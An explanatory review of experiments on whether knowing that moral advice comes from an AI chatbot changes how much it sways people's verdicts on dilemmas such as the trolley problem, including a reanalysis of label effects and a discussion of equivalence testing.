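# Does Knowing That Advice Comes From a Machine Change How Much It Sways Moral Judgment?

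## What would it mean for the source to matter, and how is it tested?

People ask chatbots like ChatGPT for moral advice, such as whether to report a colleague who pads his expenses or which side was wrong in a family quarrel. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people who deal with a chatbot learn that it is an AI system. To test whether this knowledge changes how much the advice sways moral judgment, researchers have shown people the same words attributed to different sources.

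Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) report an early experiment of this kind in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five others, starting a fresh conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers on each side. A week later, 1,851 US residents each read one of the six answers and then judged a dilemma of the same form. Some were told that the adviser was ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others read the same answers with every trace of ChatGPT removed, attributed to a "moral advisor".

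An *AI label* is a statement that advice comes from an AI system. The label may be true, as it was for half of these readers, or an experimenter may attach it at random to text of any origin. Random labels are useful because they hold the quality of the advice fixed. Without them, people might follow real chatbots less than real friends only because the chatbots gave worse advice.

### The two trolley dilemmas

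The dilemmas in this experiment come from philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander. In the *switch* version, the bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from the five and onto a track where it will kill one. In the *bridge* version (also called the footbridge), the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path.

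Both choices trade one life for five, yet most people find pushing the man harder to accept. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point to two differences in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. First, the death in the switch case is a foreseen side effect, while in the bridge case the man's body is the means of rescue. Thomson's test for this is whether you could still save the five if the one person vanished just before you acted. You could at the switch, but not on the bridge. Second, the bridge case requires personal force against the victim.

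Opinion on the bridge case is less uniform than Thomson suggested when she wrote that everybody she had asked said no. Awad and colleagues studied 70,000 website volunteers and found that, averaged across countries, 81% favoured the sacrifice at the switch and 51% favoured it on the bridge, though the sample leaned towards young, college-educated men.

These starting points limit how much effect advice can have. If 81% of people would throw the switch without advice, advice in favour of it can raise that share by at most 19 percentage points. The bridge case leaves more room for advice to move judgments in either direction. Neither case has an agreed answer to look up, so readers who follow the advice have not simply checked that it is correct.

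### Four things a label could change

Suppose a woman learns that her brother's wife is having an affair and wonders whether to tell him. An AI label on advice could affect whether she seeks it out or keeps reading it. It could also affect how she rates the advice and the adviser, for instance how wise or trustworthy she finds them. Finally, it could affect whether she thinks she ought to tell her brother and whether she does tell him, since she may not act on her conclusion.

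Researchers measure these four outcomes in different ways, and the outcomes are easy to confuse. Surveys that ask which adviser people would prefer measure seeking, and questionnaires about trust measure rating. Neither is good evidence of the verdict people reach after reading the advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked participants for both a verdict on the bridge case and a score from 0 to 6 for the adviser's moral authority. Participants gave ChatGPT a lower score than the other adviser but followed its advice about as much.

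An experiment can also miss an effect that a label does have. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had people in the UK talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy, and required at least two rounds of conversation before anyone could move on. They say their design cannot capture any effect of a label on whether people engage in the first place. Outside an experiment people can close the window, so a label that leaves participants' verdicts unchanged could still drive many people away.

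Participants have nothing at stake when they judge an imaginary trolley case. To test whether advice changes how people act, experimenters have to give them something to gain or lose, such as money they can earn by lying.

### Influence and the label effect

The standard design for measuring conclusions crosses two things: the direction of the advice (for or against an option) and the source named on it. Chance decides which combination each person sees. The *influence of advice* from a given source is then

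I(source) = P(endorse the option when advised for it) − P(endorse the option when advised against it)

where P is the share of people who endorse the option. If 70% endorse the sacrifice after advice in favour and 30% after advice against, influence is 40 percentage points. If the advice made no difference, influence would be zero. The formula needs no group that went without advice, although such a group helps if one wants to know which direction of advice did the work.

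The *label effect* is the difference between two influences:

label effect = I(AI) − I(human)

A negative number means that people gave less weight to the advice when they thought it came from a machine. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the advice depends on the label. It is easy to confuse with a simpler difference in how often people endorse the option under each label. The invented numbers below show how much the two measures can differ.

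| | Endorse after advice for | Endorse after advice against | Average endorsement | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 70% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| AI label, case A | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40 points |
| AI label, case B | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |

In case A, average endorsement is ten points lower under the AI label, perhaps because the mention of a machine makes people warier of cold calculation whichever way the machine argues. But the advice moves people by 40 points under either label, so the label has no effect on the advice's influence. In case B, average endorsement is the same under both labels, but the AI label halves the advice's influence.

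An experimenter who tested only advice in favour of the sacrifice would see 70% against 60% in both cases and could not tell them apart. So the advice has to run in both directions. (Some papers compare odds rather than percentage points, and the two scales can disagree when one group sits close to 0% or 100%.)

Another problem is that some participants do not notice the label. In the 2023 experiment, Krügel and colleagues asked participants afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. As they had announced in advance, they analysed only the 767 who answered both questions correctly. This ensures that everyone in the analysis had noticed the label, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment, because people who remember "ChatGPT" may differ from those who remember "a moral advisor".

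### Weight of advice

Research on advice-taking has an older measure, which Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled across 129 datasets. A participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's figure and may revise. Then

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

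Someone who first estimates 200 km, is told 300 and settles on 230 has given the advice a weight of 30/100, or 0.3, which is about typical. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it completely.

This measure works well for numerical estimates, such as distances, but badly for verdicts. If a person thinks the sacrifice is wrong and the adviser calls it right, the person can only keep or switch verdicts, so the weight must be zero or one. If the adviser agrees with the person's first verdict, the fraction's denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. That is a serious gap for moral advice, since many people who ask whether they were in the wrong would like to hear that they were not. Even for numerical estimates, the weight doesn't capture changes in confidence. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance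 between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that advice close to people's first estimates could raise their confidence even when they gave it no weight.

One way around the difficulty is to put the judgment on a scale. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, participants scored how trustworthy a face looked from 0 to 100, saw a score offered as advice, and could then revise their own. Participants could score the wrongness of an act in the same way, though this assumes that a step from 20 to 30 means as much as a step from 60 to 70. A mean weight of 0.3 is also ambiguous, because it could come from everyone moving three-tenths of the way toward the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it completely while the other seven ignore it.

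### Three comparisons that look alike

"Does an AI label matter?" is incomplete until one knows what the label is up against.

Many experiments compare advice labeled as coming from an AI with advice labeled as coming from a human. This shows whether people treat a machine's advice differently from a person's, but the result depends heavily on which person the label describes. For example, "a moral advisor" implies authority, and readers have to infer that the advisor is human. If they gave the advisor more weight than ChatGPT, it might be because they respected the title, not because they doubted machines. If the human label were "a stranger on the internet", they might give ChatGPT more weight.

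Comparing advice labeled as AI with unlabeled advice more closely matches the change a disclosure law makes. The result depends on what people assume about the source when there is no label. Readers of an unsigned essay probably assume a person wrote it, so they learn something new from the label.

Most people who type into a chat window already know that a machine is answering, so an AI label usually only reminds them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a prominent AI label with no label, but 98–99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Suppose, to take an extreme case, that knowing an adviser to be a machine cut its influence by 20 points. If 98% of people know without the label, it can inform only the remaining 2%, and average influence would drop by 0.4 points, too little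 for an experiment of ordinary size to detect. A null result for a reminder is therefore good evidence about the effect of reminders, and of laws that in practice require only reminders, but very weak evidence about the effect of knowing.

### Why "no significant difference" is weaker than "no difference"

Much of the evidence on AI labels consists of differences that were not statistically significant. How much we can learn from such a result depends on the size of the experiment.

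An experiment with 100 people in each of four groups (two directions of advice, two labels) might measure a label effect of −8 points. If endorsement is near half, the *95% confidence interval* extends about 20 points to either side, from −28 to +12. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval includes zero, so the result is "not significant", but it also includes −28, which would remove most of a 40-point influence. The result is therefore inconclusive. Shrinking the margin to 5 points would take roughly 1,500 people per group, or more than 6,000 in all, because the label effect is a difference between differences and combines the sampling error of all four groups.

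Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimated that between 76% and 85% of psychology papers that discuss a nonsignificant finding misinterpret it as the absence of an effect. They included softer wording, such as a statement that two groups "are similar".

An *equivalence test* is the right way to show that an effect is negligible. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that no statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but one can reject effects large enough to care about. The researcher sets a lower and an upper limit in advance, then tests separately whether the data rule out a true effect at or below the lower limit and one at or above the upper. If the data rule out both, the effect counts as practically equivalent to zero. With the usual 5% error rate for each test,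 this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies wholly between the limits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their limits at 3.7 points either side of zero on a 100-point attitude scale, and their interval for the effect of the AI label, −1.97 to 2.08, fell between them.

To compare such limits across studies with different scales, researchers often convert them into *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). Answers in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's pilot had a standard deviation of 24.5 points, so 3.7 points is a d of 0.15. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Tighter limits require more participants. Lakens calculated that a comparison of two averages needs 429 people per group with limits of 0.2, and 1,713 with limits of 0.1, to have an 80% chance of establishing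 equivalence when the true effect is zero.

An effect can pass both kinds of test if it is real but tiny. It can also pass neither, as in the invented experiment with 100 people per group. Whether two labels count as equivalent depends on the limits chosen. The 90% interval in that experiment runs from about −24 to +8, so with limits of 25 points either way, a researcher could declare the labels equivalent even though the data would still allow for a label that removed more than half of the advice's influence. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, accept that no universal rule fixes the limits, and ask researchers to state them prominently and justify them.

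## Do people want moral advice from a machine?

Most people say they would rather get moral advice from a human than from a machine. The preference is weaker when they can read advice from both. When they aren't told who wrote the advice, they rate the machine's about as highly as an expert's, or higher. Psychologists were studying similar preferences long before chatbots could give moral advice, mostly in research on forecasts from statistical models.

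### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human for forecasts that could earn them money, such as how well MBA students would do. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. The model made some mistakes, and people lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistakes. The term "algorithm aversion" now refers more broadly to preferring a human source to an algorithm of equal or better quality, or giving the human more weight.

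Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite. They asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then offered a number as advice. People moved their estimates further toward the number when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This pattern became known as algorithm appreciation, after the paper's title. The two findings are compatible, since Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

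The type of task also matters. *Task-dependent algorithm aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks they saw as subjective, such as dating advice, than for tasks they saw as objective, such as financial advice. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) found that participants objected to machines making life-and-death choices in driving, medicine, law and war, even when the choices turned out well. This objection was associated with a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried several ways to make the machines more acceptable, including limiting them to an advisory role, but found the aversion hard to eliminate. However, most of their evidence is about machines that make the decision, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague still decides for themselves.

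### What the meta-analyses found

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They propose that people prefer AI only if they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task needs no personalization (attention to a person's particular case). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales but resist it for diagnosing skin cancer, where it does at least as well as doctors, because they want someone to treat them as an individual.

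Qin and colleagues tested the idea by pooling more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and having coders rate each task on both dimensions. After removing eight outliers, they found these averages in Cohen's d, where a positive number means people preferred the AI.

| | Personalization unnecessary | Personalization needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

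Moral advice probably belongs in the bottom right cell. Whether a woman should tell her brother about his wife's affair depends on the brother, the marriage and what the family has already been through. As for capability, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked US adults how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence (*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 2024). The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5.

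The framework therefore predicts aversion to machine advice on moral questions, but this prediction has had little direct testing, because only a handful of the pooled articles concern moral decisions. The newest articles date from 2022, so hardly any of this evidence can apply to ChatGPT, which came out at the end of that year. The ratings of capability and personalization came from the coders, not the participants, who may have seen the tasks differently. The framework did work better than other ways of sorting the tasks. When the researchers sorted by how analytical or emotional a task was, no combination reliably identified the cases where people preferred AI.

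*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), the other large review, covers 440 effects from 76,142 participants. The average effect is d = −0.21, a small preference for humans. This average is fairly precise (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14), but it is a poor guide to any one setting because results vary so much between settings. The *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect in a new setting should fall 95% of the time, runs from about −1.20 to 0.78.

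Suppose one randomly chosen person rates a human adviser and another rates a machine. At the lower limit, an effect of −1.20, the human gets the higher rating about 80% of the time. At the upper limit, an effect of 0.78, the machine gets it about 71% of the time. If the true effects follow a bell curve, people would prefer the machine in roughly a third of settings. So the average alone is not enough to predict whether people in a given setting would shun a machine's moral advice, welcome it or not care.

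Aversion to AI varied with the kind of human it was compared with. The average effect was −0.27 when the human was an expert, as in four in five of the effects, but 0.01 when the human was a non-expert. People may therefore be more averse to moral advice from ChatGPT when the alternative is a professor of ethics than when it is a cousin. The AI gave an explanation in only 13 of the 440 effects, whereas a chatbot asked about a moral problem usually gives several paragraphs of reasons. Aversion has also shrunk over time. In the most recent studies, Zehnle and colleagues found that people judged humans and machines almost equally competent, though they still had warmer feelings toward the humans.

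### The Ethicist experiment

For moral advice in particular, the best evidence on preference comes from *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), which used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. The researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answer the same dilemmas. The column had published all 20 after GPT-4's release, so Appiah's answers could not have been in the model's training data. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example, so that a difference in style would not reveal the source.

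In an initial pilot, 17 experts (academics and clergy), 69 MBA students and 100 people from an online panel read answers without knowing whether GPT-4 or Appiah had written them. Some rated single answers for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48, which rules out more than a slight advantage for Appiah. Others read both answers and picked the more useful one, choosing GPT-4's 57% of the time.

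The pilot is too small to show that experts value the two kinds of advice equally, as Meincke and colleagues conclude. Only 11 experts chose between the answers, and although they picked GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, the data are compatible with a true figure anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

The main experiment was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. The researchers randomly assigned 642 participants from the online panel to one of three conditions, and each participant considered five of the dilemmas.

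| Condition | What participants saw | What they chose between | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The dilemma only | Receiving advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| B | Both answers, with the sources named | Which answer is more useful to the letter writer | 46.8% |
| C | Both answers, with the sources hidden | Which answer is more useful to the letter writer | 53.7% |

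The 19-point jump from A to B fits the idea that people start out averse to the machine and largely get over it when they see how good its advice is, but the question also changed between those conditions. In A, participants imagined that they had written the letter and chose an adviser for themselves. In B, they compared two texts. Someone can want a human adviser and still find the machine's answer more useful this time. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording may account for some of the jump, and the data don't show how much.

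In four of the dilemmas, people chose the AI less often when they saw the advice (B) than when they did not (A). These tended to be drier cases, such as whether one may move unattended gear on a beach. In them, Appiah had told the letter writer plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

Conditions B and C used the same texts and question and differed only in whether a line above each answer named its source, so comparing them isolates the effect of disclosure. Naming the sources cut the AI's share of choices by 6.9 points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2 to 13 points. This drop is the measure of aversion. The paper's abstract describes aversion as falling to 46.3% in condition C, but that figure is the share of choices in which readers preferred Appiah's answer, and they could not have been averse to a source they could not see.

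Even that gap is only partly a penalty for being a machine. Participants in B and C also rated both answers on a seven-point scale. Naming the sources lowered GPT-4's average rating by about 0.15 points and raised Appiah's by about 0.24, so more than half of the shift came from the credit people gave to a human expert. A law that makes chatbots identify themselves does not put an expert's answer next to theirs, so its effect on ratings might well be smaller. Side-by-side comparison may also exaggerate the gap. In the review by Zehnle and colleagues, the average effect was −0.38 in experiments where the same people judged both human and AI, and −0.19 where different people judged each.

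A programming error left out the attention checks that should have followed each dilemma. Careless answers add noise, which could have made the effect look smaller than it was.

The experiment cannot show whether either adviser changed anyone's mind, because participants never said, before or after reading, what they thought the letter writer ought to do. If GPT-4 and Appiah both told someone to keep a promise, a participant could pick either answer as more useful without changing their view about the promise. People may also find an answer useful because it puts into words what they already believed. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) measured both ratings and verdicts. Participants rated a human adviser as more reliable than an AI that gave identical advice, but labelling the adviser as human or AI made no detectable difference to how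 far the advice shifted their verdicts.

### Blind ratings

In Condition C, as in other experiments, readers judge moral advice without knowing its source. In Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, about 400 people each read one letter to an advice column along with the columnist's reply and one by ChatGPT. Most judged ChatGPT's reply to be more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall. ChatGPT's replies were twice as long, so the researchers ran a second survey with replies of matched length, and the result held.

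Howe and colleagues then told respondents that a computer had written one of the replies and asked them which one. Only 54% guessed correctly in the first survey and 49% in the second, close to chance. They also asked respondents whether they would want a human or a computer to answer a question of their own. In the first survey 77% chose the human, and in the second 85% did, although most had just preferred the computer's reply without knowing it. Howe and colleagues point out that telling respondents which reply was the computer's might have changed their answer.

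These percentages, like the 72.6% who chose a human expert in condition A, also depend on respondents being offered a choice between a willing human and a computer, which people seldom get in life. Someone with a moral problem late at night may have to choose between a chatbot and nobody, and none of these surveys included that choice.

Aharoni and colleagues asked 68 undergraduates in a philosophy course to explain why certain acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong, and selected the best answer for each of ten acts. A sample of 286 US adults, representative by age, gender and ethnicity, then compared these answers with GPT-4's. They rated whoever wrote GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, fairer, more trustworthy and more virtuous, though not more compassionate. Only seven suspected that some of the text came from a machine.

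When Aharoni and colleagues told participants that one answer in each pair came from a chatbot, 80% of them identified it correctly more than half the time. Many said they recognized it by its word choice and length. Readers can therefore sometimes identify a hidden source, especially if they know that a machine may be involved. The same participants rated their willingness to consult a chatbot for moral advice at an average of 2.38 out of 5.

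*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) set a higher bar than an undergraduate's explanation by comparing advice from OpenAI's later model, GPT-4o, with Appiah's column. Across 50 dilemmas, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than his, while ratings of nuance did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Meincke and colleagues note that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, in which case the model could have drawn on Appiah's own answers.

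All of these experiments measure how good the advice seems to readers. Most of the dilemmas have no agreed answer, and readers can mistake fluent prose for good judgment. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to the style of GPT-4's language. The matched style in the Ethicist experiment may be one reason GPT-4's lead there was so narrow. The models are also old, so the ratings are weak evidence of how today's chatbots would compare with Appiah. People who have since grown used to chatbots might also be more willing to consult one.

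The blind ratings do establish that the stated preference for humans is not a reaction to worse advice. *Me vs. the machine?* (2025) also suggests that the label matters. In its experiments, people rated ChatGPT's advice above human-written advice only when they did not know that ChatGPT had written it.

A similar finding from clinicians is harder to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians read replies from a Swedish newspaper's advice column alongside replies by GPT-4. They could not tell which were which, but they gave higher ratings to the replies they believed an expert had written. They could have been biased in favour of experts, or they could equally have thought a reply was good and therefore guessed that an expert wrote it. The study did not randomly assign these beliefs, so the ratings do not show whether the belief or the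 favourable opinion came first.

### Distrust of utilitarian advisers

One possible reason people want a human adviser is what they expect a machine to say. *Utilitarianism* holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone, so it can require sacrificing one person to save five. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,604 people in the UK, which tested whether people expect utilitarian advice from machines and whether they trust an adviser who gives it.

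In the first study, 1,008 participants read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers will not find a group of people in hiding. They then read advice, attributed to either a human expert or an AI, that appealed either to the greater good or to a duty not to kill. Each argument was worded the same for both sources. People trusted the AI less than the human and were less willing to rely on it for other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice than the human's, which suggests a social reason to avoid consulting a machine, or at least to keep quiet about it.

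People trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or machine, when they recommended killing someone as a means of saving others. This was partly because people trust advisers who share their view. But non-utilitarian advisers were still trusted more after Myers and Everett adjusted for how far each participant agreed with the advice.

The second experiment added dilemmas in which nobody dies. In one, a woman must choose between volunteering to build houses for strangers and spending the week with her lonely, housebound mother. Participants again put less trust in the adviser who favoured the strangers, but here whether they agreed with the advice explained the difference. Most thought she should stay with her mother.

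Myers and Everett showed 377 participants four unlabeled advisers and asked which was most likely to be an AI. Each adviser had judged three versions of a case in which a man must kill one colleague to stop a bomb from killing the others. One adviser always recommended the killing and another always rejected it. A third changed its verdict when the number of lives at stake rose to about 1,000, and the fourth did so when only the killer's gender changed. Random guessing would give each adviser 25% of the picks, but 48.5% of participants picked the one who always recommended the killing. Participants most often picked the adviser who always rejected it as the human, and they also trusted that adviser most.

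Many people imagine a machine adviser as a strict utilitarian, and they distrust strict utilitarians. This can explain only part of their preference for human advisers, because people trusted the AI less even when it argued against killing. And in the second experiment, after the adjustment for agreement, recommending a killing reduced trust in the human adviser more than trust in the AI, perhaps because people already expected such advice from a machine. Tone may matter as well. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people facing grave dilemmas credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency than a warm one, particularly when it gave utilitarian advice.

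Participants also distrusted the AI even when they agreed with it. The more they agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser about other moral problems, but the more they agreed with an AI, the less they expected to agree with it again, as if they thought its good advice was a fluke. A chatbot that gives someone one sensible answer may therefore gain little trust for the next. But we can't tell from the data whether the advisers people distrusted changed their minds anyway, because Myers and Everett recorded participants' verdicts before showing them the advice in the first two experiments, and in the other two, everyone read the same set of conflicting recommendations before giving a verdict.

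## Does naming the machine change the verdict on a moral dilemma?

People who know that advice on a moral dilemma comes from a machine still follow much of it, though knowing this may weaken its influence a little. The most detailed figures come from two trolley experiments by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl. They concluded that labeling the advice as a machine's makes almost no difference, but their percentages suggest that the label reduced ChatGPT's influence on the bridge dilemma by about a fifth.

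### The bridge results

Krügel and colleagues ran their first experiment on 21 December 2022. Its 24 conditions combined two dilemmas (switch and bridge), two directions of advice, two labels and three wordings of each answer. The analysis included 767 people, only about 32 per condition. Pooling the three wordings gives about 96 people for each combination of dilemma, direction and label.

In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues tested the bridge dilemma again with 1,269 participants who passed the same checks on who had advised them and what the advice was. By then ChatGPT's answers identified the trolley problem and no longer recommended either choice, so the researchers reused two answers from December, one for the sacrifice and one against. Each contained one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. Half the participants saw the whole answer, and the other half saw only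 the sentence of advice.

The table shows what share of participants thought it right to push the man off the bridge.

| Experiment | Adviser named | After advice for | After advice against | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022, with argument | Moral adviser | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| May 2023, with argument | Moral adviser | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
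| | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| May 2023, without argument | Moral adviser | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice had large effects under either label. In all three comparisons, most people endorsed the killing when ChatGPT had argued for it and rejected it when ChatGPT had argued against it. Removing the argument from the advice made no detectable difference, which would be odd if people followed chatbots because their reasoning is persuasive. *Justification optional*, a later version of the May paper, reports the same finding more tentatively.

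But the advice had less influence when it was labeled as ChatGPT's. Each time, fewer people endorsed the sacrifice when ChatGPT recommended it than when the moral adviser did, and more endorsed it when ChatGPT advised against it. Average endorsement was nearly the same under both labels (in December, 44.5% for the moral adviser and 44% for ChatGPT). As in case B of the invented example earlier, the label reduces the weight people give the advice but doesn't change their overall view of the sacrifice.

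### How big is the reduction?

Krügel and colleagues describe the effect of the advice in their December experiment as "almost the same" whether or not participants knew that it came from ChatGPT. But their result for the bridge dilemma is poor evidence that the two labels are equivalent. Advice labelled as coming from ChatGPT had 17 points less influence than advice attributed to a moral adviser, a reduction of nearly a third, and the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.054).

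The published percentages are enough for a rough estimate of how uncertain the figure is. Each of the four groups adds p(1 − p)/n to the squared standard error of the label effect, where p is the share who endorse the sacrifice and n is the number of people. With 96 people per group, the December standard error is

√[(0.72 × 0.28 + 0.17 × 0.83 + 0.63 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 96] = 0.089

or 8.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The May experiment had between 144 and 167 people per group if the two directions of advice were equally common, so its estimates are more precise.

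| Comparison | Label effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | −17 | 8.9 | −34 to 0 |
| May 2023, with argument | −14 | 6.7 | −27 to −1 |
| May 2023, without argument | −5 | 6.7 | −18 to +8 |
| All three pooled | −11 | 4.2 | −19 to −3 |

The pooled figure is an average that weights each comparison by its precision (one divided by the squared standard error). With the same weights, influence averages 57 points for the moral adviser and 46 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore has about four-fifths of the moral adviser's influence, though the data are compatible with anything from about two-thirds to nearly all of it.

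This is a rough calculation that no one planned before seeing the results. It starts from rounded percentages, which could put each label effect off by as much as 2 points, and it assumes equal groups. These shortcuts seem to do little harm, since the December row implies a p-value of about 0.057, close to the 0.054 that Krügel and colleagues got from the full data.

They did not notice a reduction in May because they never tested for one directly. They compared the four groups who had read advice in favour (p = 0.36) and, separately, the four who had read advice against (p = 0.19). Neither comparison tests whether influence differs between labels. If a label slightly lowers one set of figures and slightly raises the other, both results can be non-significant even if the gap between the sets has clearly shrunk.

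In the switch dilemma, used only in December, advice also moved judgments, and if anything it moved them slightly more under the ChatGPT label (z = 0.49, p = 0.622). But this is only weak evidence against a reduction. If the standard error was about 9 points, as it was for the bridge dilemma, the interval would run from roughly −13 to +22, which includes the pooled estimate of −11. The label may matter in the bridge dilemma and not in the switch dilemma, but one small comparison can't establish that.

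Some of the 11 points may also be respect for the title "moral advisor", and a less impressive human might have had no advantage.

The bridge data therefore strongly support the conclusion that moral advice keeps most of its influence when people know a machine gave it. The advice probably does lose a modest amount of influence, but this is less certain because it depends on how far one trusts the sample.

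### The people who failed the checks

Of the 1,851 people who took part in December, only 41% correctly answered both questions about who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues had said in advance that they would analyse only those people, which is reasonable because a label can't affect someone who never took it in. But participants answered the questions after giving their verdicts, so the verdicts may have affected who answered correctly.

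Suppose the label makes no difference, so that with either adviser 70% of people endorse the sacrifice after advice for it and 30% after advice against it. Suppose also that people who followed the human moral adviser remember the advice better than people who went against it, so that 60% of the first group pass the checks and 40% of the second. Under the ChatGPT label, half of each group pass. Among those who pass, the ChatGPT figures are still 70% and 30%, but the moral adviser's become 78% and 22%. The moral adviser's advice now appears to shift endorsement by 56 points and ChatGPT's by 40. Excluding people who failed the checks has created the entire label effect of −16 points.

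These numbers are invented, and the filter could equally have hidden part of a real effect, but losing 59% of a sample could easily produce an error as large as the 11 points at issue. The filter may also exaggerate the influence of both advisers, since people who ignored the advice probably failed the checks more often. Analyzing all 1,851 people by the label they saw would restore the protection of random assignment, but it would be a weaker test of the effect of knowing the advice's source, because so many of them had not registered the label.

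The participants also can't have known much about ChatGPT. In December 2022, many would have first learned of it from the experiment's one-line description. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years may trust advice labeled as a chatbot's more than they did, or less.

### More dilemmas, weaker advice

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, provides a larger body of evidence. Its four experiments were all in German, mostly with students or other well-educated adults. They used advice written by ChatGPT, with a short justification. Wolff attributed the advice to either an AI or a human adviser, who differed between experiments.

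| Experiment | Participants | Human adviser | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mostly sacrificial dilemmas | 1,168 | A moral expert | 54.8% of decisions matched the advice | 54.1% |
| 2. Everyday dilemmas | 754 | The majority in an earlier survey | 58.8% (close others), 56.1% (strangers) | 56.9% (close others), 58.3% (strangers) |
| 3. Two advisers who disagree | 361 | A person with a photograph | 361 decisions sided with the AI | 352 sided with the human |
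| 4. Advice against a first decision | 358 | An earlier participant with a portrait | 13.1% switched | 16.7% switched |

The percentages in the first two rows are the share of decisions that matched the advice, and a person who ignores random advice will still match it half the time. When equal numbers of people are advised each way, influence in percentage points is twice the matching percentage, minus 100. The AI's 54.8% is therefore an influence of about 10 points, and the human expert's 54.1% is about 8.

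That is a small fraction of the influence Krügel and colleagues measured. Participants in Wolff's first experiment faced nine dilemmas in a row, and the same adviser might appeal to the greater good in one and to strict duty in the next, which could have made it less credible. The advice was also worded as a gentle suggestion, and the Regensburg figures are not limited to people who could recall what the adviser had said.

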